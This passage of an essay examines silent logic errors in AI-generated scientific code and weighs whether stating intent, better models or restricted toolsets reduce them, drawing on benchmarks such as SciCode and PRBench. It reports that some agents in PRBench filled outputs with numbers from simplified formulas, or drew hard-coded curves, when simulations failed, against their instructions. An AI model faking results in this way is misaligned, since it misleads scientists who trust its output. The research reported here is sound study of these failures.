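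But the argument doesn't show that such errors are common. Suppose a share p of the scientists who send a certain request want the first quantity and the rest want the second. A model that always assumes the more common meaning is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). That is no better than a coin toss if p is 0.5, but if p is 0.99, the model is wrong about one request in a hundred.

The last clause of step 5 is the easiest to dispute, because the intent may also be recorded in a data file, a methods section or the conventions of a field. Writing a formal specification doesn't avoid the problem, because the specification can misstate the intent. Lahiri accepts that only the user can judge whether the specification is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) adds that users who don't know the programming language cannot check whether a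 program satisfies their intent.

### One request, two daily means

Suppose a scientist asks for "the mean temperature for each day" and supplies readings taken every three hours. Here are the readings for one day, starting at midnight.

```python
day = np.array([8, 7, 6, 10, 16, 18, 13, 10])

day.mean()                       # 11.0   average of all readings
(day.max() + day.min()) / 2      # 12.0   midpoint of the highest and lowest
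```

The second line is standard practice, though it may look like a beginner's shortcut. According to *Daily mean temperature estimate at the US SUFRAD stations*, thousands of weather stations worldwide estimate the daily mean this way. *Estimating daily mean temperature from synoptic climate observations* (Ma and Guttorp, 2012) notes that many countries use the highest and lowest temperatures, while others use readings at fixed times of day.

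A scientist extending a long record from a station that used the midpoint needs 12. Switching to the average of all readings would make this day a degree cooler and could create a false drop in the record. A scientist estimating how much heat a building loses over the day needs something closer to 11, because the building loses heat at every hour. Both lines of code run without an error and give plausible results.

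The choice can also affect conclusions about climate change. Gehne (2024), in *Trends in Daily Temperatures and the Diurnal Cycle*, compared the two methods for 1940 to 2019 and found that they give different long-term trends. The trends differed most over tropical land, where averaging readings from throughout the day gave the larger trend.

### What models do with an ambiguous request

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the situation in step 4. It used 51 tasks in which an AI agent has to predict one column of a table, altered so that it was unclear which column. In one task, the agent originally had to predict `count`, the demand for shared bicycles. In the ambiguous version, that column was renamed `val_1`, the table also had a decoy column called `val_2`, and the agent was asked to predict "value". The decoys had the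 same distribution of values as the real columns and were usually about as easy to predict, so the data gave almost no clue about which one was meant.

The five models predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the tasks, and at most 4% of their final answers flagged the ambiguity in a way that would have let a user correct it. Greater ability didn't reliably help, since the lowest and highest error rates came from the two strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

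Stoisser and colleagues then let each agent ask one question of up to 50 words, which another model answered truthfully. Wrong choices fell to between 2% and 24%, so missing information had caused most of them. But the agents were poor at judging when to ask. In a second set of 61 tasks, the request left out how the predictions would be scored. Under instructions meant to limit unnecessary questions, GPT-5.4 never asked about the scoring and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of the tasks. Under looser instructions, agents asked needless questions on clear tasks, often about style.

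These percentages don't measure how often models misread real requests, because Stoisser and colleagues deliberately removed the clues, which pushes p towards 0.5. Real tables usually have informative column names.

Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025), in *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, gave five open models a more ordinary task, analysing and plotting 84 data sets, including 61 from NASA's Earth-observing satellites. They tested each data set with a detailed prompt and a simple one. On the NASA data, about 30% of the scripts by Devstral-24B, a small model from Mistral, were correct with detailed prompts and 21% with simple ones. The researchers attributed many of the models' failures to ambiguous prompts.

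This gives the intent view only modest support. The detailed prompts also named software libraries and gave each variable's location in the file, details that have little to do with what the scientist wants to know. Even with these prompts, about 70% of Devstral's scripts failed or gave wrong results.

Chakroborti and colleagues also tried to remove ambiguity automatically. Their program matched words in the request to names inside the data file and added the exact locations to the prompt. More scripts from all five models then ran, but the share with correct results barely rose. The file contained the location of the temperatures but not what the scientist wanted done with them, so most of the scripts that no longer crashed gave wrong or incomplete output. Chakroborti and colleagues consider this progress because they think users can fix wrong output more easily than a crash. That may be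 true of a blank map, which is easy to notice, but users may miss less obvious errors.

### A black hole that is wrong under every reading

Some silent errors are wrong whatever the scientist meant. *AInsteinBench* (Duston, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 244 tasks from six scientific codebases. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44%. One task was to rewrite a missing file in the Einstein Toolkit, which simulates black holes and other strongly curved regions of space. The file sets up two black holes joined by a wormhole, a solution of Einstein's equations that Charles Misner found in 1960.

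The solution depends on a number ψ at each point in space, which determines how much distances there are stretched. The program computes it as a sum over whole numbers n from −N to N:

ψ = Σₙ 1/|sinh(μn)| × 1/√(x² + y² + (z + coth(μn))²),

where μ is a fixed parameter of the wormhole. The formula breaks down at n = 0, because sinh(0) is zero and coth(0) is infinite. Multiplying the two denominators together solves this. Each term becomes

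1/√((x² + y²) sinh²(μn) + (z sinh(μn) + cosh(μn))²),

and since sinh(0) = 0 and cosh(0) = 1, the term for n = 0 is exactly 1.

The model's code skipped n = 0 and started the sum at 0, so it lost this 1. It also left out the absolute value, which made the terms with negative n negative. The simulation ran, but the largest value of one component of the geometry was 2.26 instead of 80.18. Correcting two lines fixed the result. Duston and colleagues write that these "are not programming errors detectable by compilers or unit tests". They found the mistakes by comparing the output with reference data.

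No one who asked for this spacetime could have wanted the model's version. Far from the black holes, space should be nearly flat, with ψ close to 1, but the code leaves out a term, so ψ falls towards 0 instead. The sign error also makes the positive and negative terms cancel on the plane halfway between the black holes, so ψ is exactly 0 there and all distances in the plane vanish. A physicist could work this out from the formula and the code without asking the scientist.

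A supporter of the intent view could reply that the request named the spacetime, so the intent was settled and the model failed to carry it out. That is a fair defence of the argument, but it weakens the case for stating the intent as a remedy, since doing so did not prevent the error. In another task, the request specified a minimum distance between a molecule and its repeated copies in a simulation. The agent measured the molecule only along the three coordinate axes, which can make a slanted simulation box too small. The code would run, but the molecule could interact with its own copies.

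Song and colleagues found the same gap between a specification and the code when they tested simulation files. With OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol, 68% of the files that ran encoded the wrong physics, and the problem persisted when the model first wrote down the specification it meant to follow. They also tested a program that compares a file's equations with a specification and reports the differences to the model. If the specification was the model's own reading of the request, the report could introduce mistakes from that reading into the code. The program was at first less useful than having the model check itself, and became more useful as the mistakes in the specification were corrected.

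### Problems that a model can find in the data

Many silent errors come from a trap in the data, such as mixed units or missing records. A scientist can warn the model only about traps they know of. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* therefore uses a benchmark called DiscRun-Bench to test separately whether a model can find a trap unaided and whether it can deal with one that the request names.

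The benchmark has 33 task variants in ten groups. All variants in a group use the same data, but only some of the requests mention a trap. One group uses historical membership of the S&P 500 share index. An agent that includes only companies still in the index today will overstate past returns, because it leaves out many companies that failed.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reported 57% of the traps that the request had not named, and 76% of the target traps in tests that included hints. Chen and Arifuzzaman then told it to write a short plan before starting and check its answer afterwards, without telling it anything about the particular data set. The two rates rose to 74% and 93%. The model could evidently find many of the traps it had missed, but nothing had prompted it to look for them. A general instruction provided most of the benefit a scientist would get from listing those traps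 in the request.

Without the plan, Haiku's miss rate varied widely by type of trap. It missed a needed unit conversion in only 1 of 19 cases, but it missed all 18 mismatches between a file's format and its documentation. The planning method did not help two weaker models. The study used automatic keyword matching, a rough measure, to judge whether an answer had mentioned a trap.

Finding a problem in the data isn't always enough to decide how to handle it. A model can detect without help that a river gauge has no data for March, but whether to estimate the missing values or leave March out depends on what the scientist wants to learn.

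### Getting the intent from documents or a question

Scientists rarely need to spell out everything, because much of their intent is recorded elsewhere. If a file contains only daily highs and lows, the scientist can't mean the average of all readings. Established code can be just as informative. Duston and colleagues describe a request to add two functions to PySCF, a quantum chemistry program. The request gave little more than the functions' names and arguments, but the names indicated what to compute and in what order to store it because they followed the pattern of existing functions.

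Written sources can be wrong, though. The documentation for the black-hole task omitted the absolute value from the formula, so a model that followed it would have made one of the two mistakes. The paper behind the simulation of trapped atoms had a similar omission, and *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* concludes that human reviewers are needed because they can reason beyond the source document.

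Models may also make little use of a methods section. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 published studies, with five runs per study. Given the data and a claim to test, the model came close to the original effect size in 24% of studies when it also had the whole paper, 24% when the methods section was removed and 22% when it had only the abstract. If the methods section had determined the model's analysis, removing it should have lowered the success rate. However, the prompt asked for one reasonable analysis of the claim, not a copy of the original, so the model was free to depart from the paper's methods.

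Asking the scientist is the most direct solution, and models sometimes do it. *AM-Bench* (2026) records an OpenAI model asking "Which company should I identify transactions for" when a request didn't name one. But the model had nothing to search for without a company name. A request for daily mean temperatures is more dangerous because the model can complete it without noticing that it made a choice.

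Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that looks for such choices. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ and has the user judge whether a proposed output is right. For the temperature request, it could show the scientist the eight readings above with 12 as the proposed answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The scientist doesn't have to write a specification or anticipate the ambiguity. But if every candidate program averages all the readings, TiCoder won't find a difference to show the scientist.

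### Errors and defensible choices

A defensible choice is one that a competent scientist could make and justify for the question at hand. Both daily means are defensible for the request as worded, although one may not be what the scientist meant. An error has no such justification. Suppose a faulty join duplicates the 3 p.m. reading:

```python
np.append(day, day[5]).mean()    # 11.8
```

No definition of a daily mean counts one reading twice, so 11.8 is wrong however the request is interpreted. It lies between the two defensible answers, 11 and 12, which shows that a result can fall within the range of defensible answers and still be wrong.

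This makes Holtdirk and colleagues' results hard to interpret. In the 169 studies with usable estimates, the model reached the same conclusion as the original authors 80% of the time but matched their effect size to within 0.05 standard deviations only 24% of the time. Holtdirk and colleagues say that an exact reproduction should be judged against the published number, but a test of whether a finding is robust should be judged against the range of results from defensible reanalyses.

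Human analysts had already reanalysed some of the studies. In the 82 that allowed a comparison, the humans matched the published effect size 28% of the time and the model 40%. The spread of the model's results across runs was also broadly similar to the spread among humans. A mismatch is therefore not necessarily a coding error. But similar spreads don't show that all the model's differences were legitimate, and Holtdirk and colleagues say that separating legitimate differences from errors is difficult even for human reanalyses. A few cases were clearly errors, including nine runs in which the agent reported one kind of test statistic as another, which produced an effect size of about 40,000.

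Sometimes a single choice accounts for nearly all the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents the same stock market data and asked how trading volume had changed. Some agents counted shares and others counted dollars, which give different trends when the share price changes. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points. Specifying "dollar" or "share" volume in the request would have removed most of the disagreement.

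Other cases need far more specification than one added word. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. An AI auditor then rejected a third of the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. The remaining analyses still differed widely, and for one data set they even found effects in opposite directions, because the agents had chosen different control variables and statistical methods.

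These results are a problem for the intent view, because a scientist may never have thought about which control variables to include and so may have no intent to state. The choice then requires statistical judgement, and experts may disagree. Gao and Xiao had a model rate the analytic options in ten published papers as valid or invalid before it saw any results. In three of the papers, the model rated the option behind the main finding invalid, although the researchers who chose it presumably considered it defensible.

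### Evidence that would weaken the view

The view would matter much less in practice if most silent errors in real research code resembled the black-hole mistake. To find out, researchers could collect such errors and ask experts which ones they can identify from the request, the data and the code alone. In a related count, *SciCode-Verified* (2026) found 177 scientific defects in a coding benchmark, 77 of which were conventions that the questions had left open. This suggests that unstated intent is a substantial problem, but benchmark questions may be vaguer or more precise than the requests scientists write at work.

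Another useful test would be to give models real requests, with the original file names and documentation, and compare their interpretations with what the scientists say they meant. If the two matched 99% of the time, asking scientists to write full specifications would rarely be worth the effort. Advance specifications would also be less necessary if models reliably flagged the requests that needed clarification, although the scientist would still have to provide it.

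## The view that better models will remove most of these errors

According to the second view, scientists will soon no longer need to spend time on specifications and clarifying questions, because silent logic errors come mostly from gaps in knowledge and from carelessness. A model that omits area weights lacks a piece of climate science or fails to apply it, and a model that writes `row` instead of `col` makes a careless mistake. Newer models have fewer of these gaps and make fewer careless mistakes. They should also guess unstated conventions correctly more often, so elaborate safeguards that a lab builds around today's models may be outdated within a year.

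Supporters of this view can grant that no model will know which daily mean a scientist meant if neither the request nor the data indicates it. They need only claim that most silent errors have other causes.

Test scores have risen quickly. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on open-ended questions about scientific data sets. Llama 3.3-70B, released in late 2024, answered 7% correctly. DeepSeek R1, from early 2025, answered 42% correctly, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, answered 58%. Training on similar questions also raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from 5% to 55%.

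Hamdi (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend and vibrate. The models could not run their code before submitting it. The best model succeeded in 87.1% of its attempts.

### Low scores that were the benchmark's fault

Scores on SciCode, a prominent benchmark, had stopped rising, though. Scientists put it together in 2024 from 80 research-level problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science, 65 of which form the test set. Each problem has several steps. For each step, a model writes a function, and the tests compare its output with a stored reference answer. A model solves a problem only if every step passes. By July 2026 the strongest models all passed between 56% and 60% of the steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

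*SciCode-Verified* traced this plateau to faults in the benchmark. For each test problem, one expert in the field worked out the correct answer, ran the reference solution against its own tests, and logged every defect with a proposed fix. A second expert then had to reproduce each defect and try to refute its fix. The auditors redid any fix that failed this review. All the experts belonged to the same team, so the audit was not independent.

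They found 263 defects. One problem, about focusing a laser beam, had no unique answer, so they dropped it and corrected the other 262 defects. Of these, 192 caused the tests to reject correct solutions, 8 let wrong solutions pass, and 62 made no difference to the grading. The 192 affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems. Some tests required more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides. Others accepted a random simulation only if it drew the same random numbers as the reference.

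Many questions also left out a convention that the reference answer depended on, in a few cases the order of the axes. One task asked for the temperature of a plate at each time and place, in an array with x as the second dimension and y as the third, but the reference array had y second and x third. A model that followed the instruction literally could have produced the right temperatures and failed every test.

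The auditors ran twelve models on both versions of the benchmark. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Steps passed, original | Steps passed, corrected | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
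| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

This is the best evidence for the optimistic view, because most of the apparent limit on the models came from the test.

However, the gain came from both corrected tests and clearer questions. GPT-5.5 originally passed 160 of 287 steps. When the auditors graded the same code with the corrected tests, it passed 200. It reached 273 only when it wrote new code for the corrected questions, which stated the missing conventions. So at least 40 of the 113 extra passes were correct programs that had failed the old tests. Most of the others probably depended on the clearer questions, although a second attempt can also succeed by luck. A scientist who leaves the same conventions unstated should expect results closer to those on the original questions.

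### Silent errors in the human-written answers

The auditors classed 33 of the defects as a wrong method, sign or symmetry in the reference material. Many were mistakes in the problem text. For example, the background to a task about pricing a call option (the right to buy a share) gave the formula for a put option (the right to sell one), and a formula for the mass of a neutron star had r³ where it needed r². But in at least four problems, the reference answers themselves were wrong.

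One of the four problems concerned a lens made of two kinds of glass glued together. The reference function took one refractive index too many, so light passed from the first glass into the same glass without bending at the join, and the reference answers in effect described a single lens. In another problem, the reference calculation subtracted a term that it should have added. The resulting matrix should have been a rotation, which leaves the total strength of a wave unchanged, but the wrong sign made it change that total. Both programs ran normally and returned believable numbers, which then served as the standard for judging models.

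The tests contained silent errors too. One was supposed to accept an energy within 2 units of the reference value:

```python
np.abs(energy - energy_ref < 2)    # as written
np.abs(energy - energy_ref) < 2    # as intended
```

In the first line, the closing bracket is in the wrong place, so Python makes the comparison first and then takes the absolute value of True or False. If the reference is 10 and a program returns −500, the difference is −510, which is less than 2, so the test passes. In a task on how semiconductors absorb light, two of the three reference answers were zero and the third was about 10⁻²⁷. `np.allclose` treats such numbers as equal to zero by default, so a function that always returned 0 would have passed.

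These mistakes had remained in a benchmark that government evaluators and national laboratories use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored 280 model configurations on it. Users had reported similar grading faults on SciCode's public issue tracker, but finding most of the serious ones required redoing the physics. If experts make silent errors even when writing reference answers, a model does not have to be perfect to be as reliable as the people it replaces. However, the audit does not give an error rate for human scientists, because it counted defects in questions and tests as well as in code.

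### Agents that accepted an anomalous result

SciCode divides each problem into small steps, while *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) sets a longer task. It gives AI agents 30 published physics papers, and the agents must write code from scratch to reproduce the published numbers. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, which provided trusted results for comparison.

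The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for code correctness and 21% for data accuracy. No agent scored above 90% on all the measures in any task.

The agents often described the right equations in their notes and then made a small mistake in the code. In one task about laser pulses, the code left out a step that reorders the frequencies. This put the pulse 500 femtoseconds too early and left the time window of interest nearly empty. In a nuclear physics task, an agent replaced the paper's equations with a simpler version. The total binding energies and nuclear sizes were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

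A physicist who plotted the laser pulse would have noticed the empty window at once. The nuclear result is more dangerous because the quantities that people check first look right. The agents handled both kinds of error badly. Qiu and colleagues write that when an output was wrong but no error message appeared, the agent "almost never reasons backward from the anomaly" to its cause. The logs contained few of the usual debugging steps, such as testing a function on a case with an exact solution or comparing an intermediate value with a known limit.

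Some agents turned a visible failure into a silent one. When a simulation crashed or ran too slowly, they filled the output files with numbers from simplified formulas, although the instructions forbade this. In one case, the plotting scripts skipped the simulation and drew exponential curves from hard-coded decay constants.

Qiu and colleagues published their results in March 2026, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so 34% is probably out of date as a measure of ability. The missing checks are a bigger problem for the optimistic view, because a model that makes fewer mistakes but never investigates an odd result will still leave the remaining mistakes in its work.

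### Better at finding the variables than at choosing the method

To study how the errors change as models improve, Shi and colleagues sorted wrong answers by the first stage at which the analysis failed: misunderstanding the question, picking the wrong variables, using the wrong method, misjudging how the variables relate, or drawing a conclusion the analysis did not support.

The weaker Llama models often picked the wrong variables. Stronger models did this much less, but many of their analyses failed at a later stage. GPT-5.4 usually failed by choosing or applying the wrong method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose better methods but more often misread the relationships between variables. GPT-5.4 answered 95% of the questions that asked it to describe data, 53% of those about cause and effect, and 35% of those that asked for a prediction.

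This pattern is unwelcome for silent errors because a wrong statistical method usually runs, whereas a wrong variable name can stop a program. One reason for caution is that Shi and colleagues recorded only the first error in each answer, so a weak model that picked the wrong variable could have gone on to choose the wrong method without adding to the count of method errors. Another is that the models returned their reasoning and an answer, not a program, so the study measures scientific judgement more directly than it measures coding.

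Models make similar mistakes in code on the corrected SciCode problems. The high scores in the table come from a version that includes an expert-written background explaining the science behind each step. Without it, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.1% to 82.6% on steps and from 90.6% to 65.6% on whole problems. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.1% to 57.8% on whole problems, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 87.5% to 51.6%.

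One problem about fluid-like transport spelled out an unusual form of the equations, but GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all used the textbook form. They followed the stated form only when the background repeated it at the point where they had to write the code. In another problem, about tiny particles held in place by laser light, the three models produced different equations. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the frequencies.

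### Repairs that passed every visible test

Scientists also use models to repair existing software. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 such tasks from 98 public code repositories in 20 fields. In one, a chemistry program changes the unit of length for its grid but not for a threshold that depends on it. In another, a program for analysing brain scans and similar measurements has a sign error that the model must correct in every branch that loads data.

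An agent received the code, a description of the problem and a set of visible tests. After it submitted a repair, Xu and colleagues ran hidden tests, many of which changed the size of the data, the boundary values or the order of the inputs. A repair counted as a success only if it passed every hidden test.

Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 47.9% of the tasks, though it had scored 96.6% on the visible tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed every visible test in all 119 tasks, but 69 of its repairs (58%) failed at least one hidden test.

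Xu and colleagues also read the failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. The table compares the weakest of their eight agents with two of the strongest.

| Outcome | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 17 | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong or incomplete scientific concept | 26 | 18 | 24 |
| Repaired only the visible symptom | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Repaired one part but not the rest of the system | 33 | 21 | 21 |
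| Handled the known case but not related ones | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| Attempt did not run properly | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 solved 40 more tasks than Qwen3.5-397B and almost never stopped at the visible symptom, but it got the science wrong in 24 tasks, nearly as many as Qwen's 26. GPT-5.6 Sol solved fewer tasks than Opus 5 but also made fewer scientific mistakes, so these mistakes do not decline steadily as scores rise.

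Giving the agents more scientific explanation did not reliably help. In the 91 tasks where Xu and colleagues could add or remove it, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 33 without the explanation and 29 with it, while the weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 15 without it and 21 with it. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The SciCode audit gives reason to ask whether these hidden tests are also too strict. Xu and colleagues inspected every task by hand, but that may not be enough, since scientists had curated SciCode too. Many failures were also partial, since Claude Opus 5's repairs scored an average of 75% on the hidden tests. In scientific software, though, a repair that works for one ordering of the inputs but fails for another can be worse than no repair.

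### Pass rates and the share of completed runs that are wrong

A pass rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, so it counts a crash and a silent error as the same kind of failure. A crash wastes a scientist's time, but a silent error can end up in a paper. A scientist with a finished result therefore needs to know what share of completed runs are wrong.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show three models that each attempt the same 100 tasks.

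| Invented example | Crashed | Completed and right | Completed but wrong | Pass rate | Share of completed runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36% | 4 of 40, or 10% |
| Newer model | 20 | 64 | 16 | 64% | 16 of 80, or 20% |
| Later model | 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 5 of 100, or 5% |

The newer model has 36 total failures, down from 64 for the old one, and its pass rate is nearly twice as high. But its finished results are twice as likely to be wrong. It completes 40 more tasks than the old model, with 28 more right answers and 12 more wrong ones. The error rate among finished results can rise like this because the tasks where the old model's code crashed tend to be harder.

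In general, if p is the pass rate and c is the share of attempts that crash, the share of completed runs that are wrong is

w = 1 − p/(1 − c).

The fraction of completed runs that give wrong answers rises whenever the share of all runs that complete, 1 − c, grows by a larger factor than the pass rate. In the example, completed runs doubled while right answers grew by a factor of about 1.8.

The formula also supports the optimists' view. Since c can't be negative, w can never exceed 1 − p. At a pass rate of 50%, w could be anything from 0 to 50%. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed 98.3% of the corrected SciCode steps, so even if none of its failures was a crash, at most 1.7% of its completed steps failed the tests. At pass rates that high, the distinction between crashes and silent errors hardly matters.

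Some evidence suggests that crashes disappear first as models improve. According to *SciCodePile* (2026), 85% to 87% of the failures by StarCoder2, an older family of models, were syntax errors, while GPT-4o mostly wrote valid code that failed during the tests. Crashes can also share a simple cause. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a weaker model whose code produced 85 type errors, all because its functions lacked default values for their inputs, so one change to how the model writes functions could prevent all of them.

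Few studies report the share of completed runs that are wrong. *CausalVerify* (2026) does so for programs that estimate cause and effect from data. Seven models attempted 100 scenarios each. Of the 700 attempts, 426 ran to the end and 360 (51%) were correct. Most of the failures were missing or crashing code, but 66 of the completed runs (15.5%) were wrong. In 15 of those 66, the program failed to report the effect at all, which a user would notice. Not counting those 15 as errors lowers the share to about 12%.

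In this study, better models had a lower share of wrong results, as the optimistic view predicts. At least 93% of the completed runs by the Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models were correct, compared with 79.5% for the older GPT-4o.

The simulation files that Song and colleagues tested show no such decline. Among the files that ran, the share that described the wrong physical problem was higher for the newer GPT-6 Sol than for the three older models combined. One explanation is that standard methods for estimating causes leave a model fewer choices than a physical simulation does, where it has to set every boundary condition and coefficient itself.

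An average can also hide how unreliable a model is on a single task. When Hamdi let some models run and revise their code, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a finite element task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. In 19.4% of cases, then, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A scientist who has seen the model solve a problem correctly therefore can't assume that the next run will be correct.

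Better models also encourage people to use them more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab completes 1,000 analyses a year and 10% are wrong, which makes 100 wrong results. If a better model cuts the error rate to 5% but the lab now completes 5,000 analyses a year, it will have 250 wrong results.

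## The view that models should be restricted in what they may write

The more analyses a lab runs, the more scripts it has to check. Supporters of the third view would reduce that work by giving models less to write. For example, an expert could write and test one function for averaging over a river basin and use it in every later analysis, instead of reviewing new averaging code in each script. The possible restrictions range from array libraries that name each axis to systems in which the model writes no analysis code.

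### Naming the axes

Xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays, lets programmers refer to an axis by name instead of position. It calls an axis a dimension, or `dim` in code. Here is the square table of stations and days again, with xarray imported as `xr`.

```python
temps = xr.DataArray([[10, 12, 14],
                      [20, 22, 24],
                      [30, 32, 34]], dims=("station", "day"))

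temps.mean(dim="day")       # [12, 22, 32]   one mean per station
temps.T.mean(dim="day")     # [12, 22, 32]   the same after swapping rows and columns
temps.mean(dim="days")      # error: no such dimension
temps.mean(dim="station")   # [20, 22, 24]   one mean per day
```

If the rows and columns are swapped, `axis=1` averages over the stations instead of the intended dimension. If the dimensions are named, their order makes no difference, and users no longer need to keep track of it, according to Xarray's *Data Structures* tutorial. A misspelt name raises an error.

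But the last line is as valid as the first, and it is wrong if the scientist wants station means. The wording of a request can even mislead a model. For "the mean temperature for each station", the correct dimension is "day", which isn't in the request, and a model that copies "station" into the brackets gets daily means. A human reviewer is still more likely to notice the mistake when dimensions are named, because anyone can compare `dim="station"` with the request, while checking `axis=0` requires knowing the table's layout.

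Mathematical formulas have the same weakness. In *Named Tensor Notation*, Chiang, Rush and Barak (2021) give the example of the standard formula for attention, a central calculation in language models. The formula compares each item in one list (the queries) with each item in another (the keys), then turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, but it doesn't show whether they should add up to 1 for each query or for each key. If the lists are equally long, the table of scores is square and both versions run. Chiang and colleagues warn that "the implementation of an incorrect interpretation might still run without errors", and they propose writing the name of the axis under each operation.

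Naming axes also prevents many broadcasting errors. Xarray matches axes by name, so `counts / counts.sum(dim="gene")` divides each cell's counts by that cell's own total, without `keepdims`. Subtracting measured values from predictions also works if both arrays use the same axis name, such as "sample". If a model names the axis "sample" in one array and "row" in the other, xarray builds the same unwanted n by n table that NumPy did.

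Labels also introduce some silent behaviour. By default, arithmetic in xarray keeps only the labels that both arrays share. If a scientist subtracts rainfall for 1990 to 2019 from rainfall for 1991 to 2020, the result covers only the 29 shared years, and xarray gives no warning that it dropped 1990 and 2020. NumPy would do worse, because it would subtract each year's rainfall from the next year's. The *Computation* page of xarray's user guide also gives an example of a weighted mean that goes wrong when a value is missing.

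```python
data    = xr.DataArray([np.nan, 2, 4])
weights = xr.DataArray([8, 1, 1])

data.weighted(weights).mean()             # 3.0
(data * weights).sum() / weights.sum()    # 0.6
```

The handwritten formula skips the missing value in the first sum, which gives 6, but still counts its weight in the second, which gives 10. The built-in function leaves out both the value and its weight, so it divides 6 by 2. A model could easily write the wrong line by following the textbook formula for a weighted mean.

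Xarray's defaults for combining data sets are also "overly permissive", according to Development Seed's *Default Xarray combine parameters*. Since August 2025, users have been able to switch on stricter defaults.

Labels also disappear when a program passes the data to a function that accepts only plain arrays. Xarray has a helper for such calls that moves the named axis to the last position, but the programmer then usually has to write `axis=-1` inside the function.

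### Attaching units

*Scipp* (Heybrock, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) describes a library for neutron research that adds physical units to named axes. Each array carries its unit, and the library raises an error if an operation combines incompatible units. It also raises an error if the coordinates of two arrays differ, whereas xarray would keep only the data at the coordinates they share.

Such a library would catch some of the unit errors described earlier. If code multiplies a length by the lattice spacing one time too many, the result is an area, and adding it to a length raises an error. But a library can check units only if the program uses it throughout, and the simulation script with the oversized block of metal contained only plain numbers.

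Many mistakes also leave the unit unchanged. A mean over the wrong axis is still in degrees. Area weights based on the cosine of latitude have no unit, so a global mean temperature comes out in kelvin with or without them. To prevent a model from leaving the weights out, somebody has to take the choice of weights away from it.

### Workflows built from validated tools

In April 2026, Zhou, Qian and Leung tested a much stronger restriction in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* Their system, ESFlow, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lets a model choose and connect validated tools but not write any analysis code.

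ESFlow has 24 tools, each an ordinary Python function, with about 5,000 lines of code in total. They download observations, extract climate model output, match river gauges to grid cells, compute statistics and draw maps. Each tool has a short description of its inputs and outputs, and a program gathers the descriptions into a catalogue. The AI model reads the catalogue and the scientist's request, then writes a list of steps. In simplified form, part of a list might look like this:

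```
- id: et
  tool: extract_gridded_field
  variable: QVEGE+QVEGT+QSOIL
  years: [1985, 1986, 1987, 1988, 1989]
- id: stats
  tool: compute_zonal_stats
  field_file: ${et.outputs.field_file}
```

The first step adds up evaporation from plants, water released through their leaves, and evaporation from soil to get evapotranspiration, the total water that returns from the land to the air. The second step averages it over regions. The area weighting is built into `compute_zonal_stats`, so the model can't leave it out.

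A separate program checks the list against the catalogue before running it and rejects unknown tools and parameters. If a step fails, the program skips every step that depends on it. It also saves the list with a record of the code version, so another scientist can repeat the analysis without a language model.

Zhou and colleagues wrote seven tasks based on five years of output from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model. The easiest took three steps and summarised the flow of six rivers, including the Amazon and the Danube. The hardest took 23 steps and compared the simulated water cycle in the six river basins with observations. Six language models attempted each task four times with the tools and four times in free Python, for a total of 168 runs per method. In the free Python runs, the models received the file locations, variable names and grid structure, and had to write a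 complete script in one attempt.

Each run received one of four grades:

- **Success:** the numbers match a reference run, and all the required plots exist.
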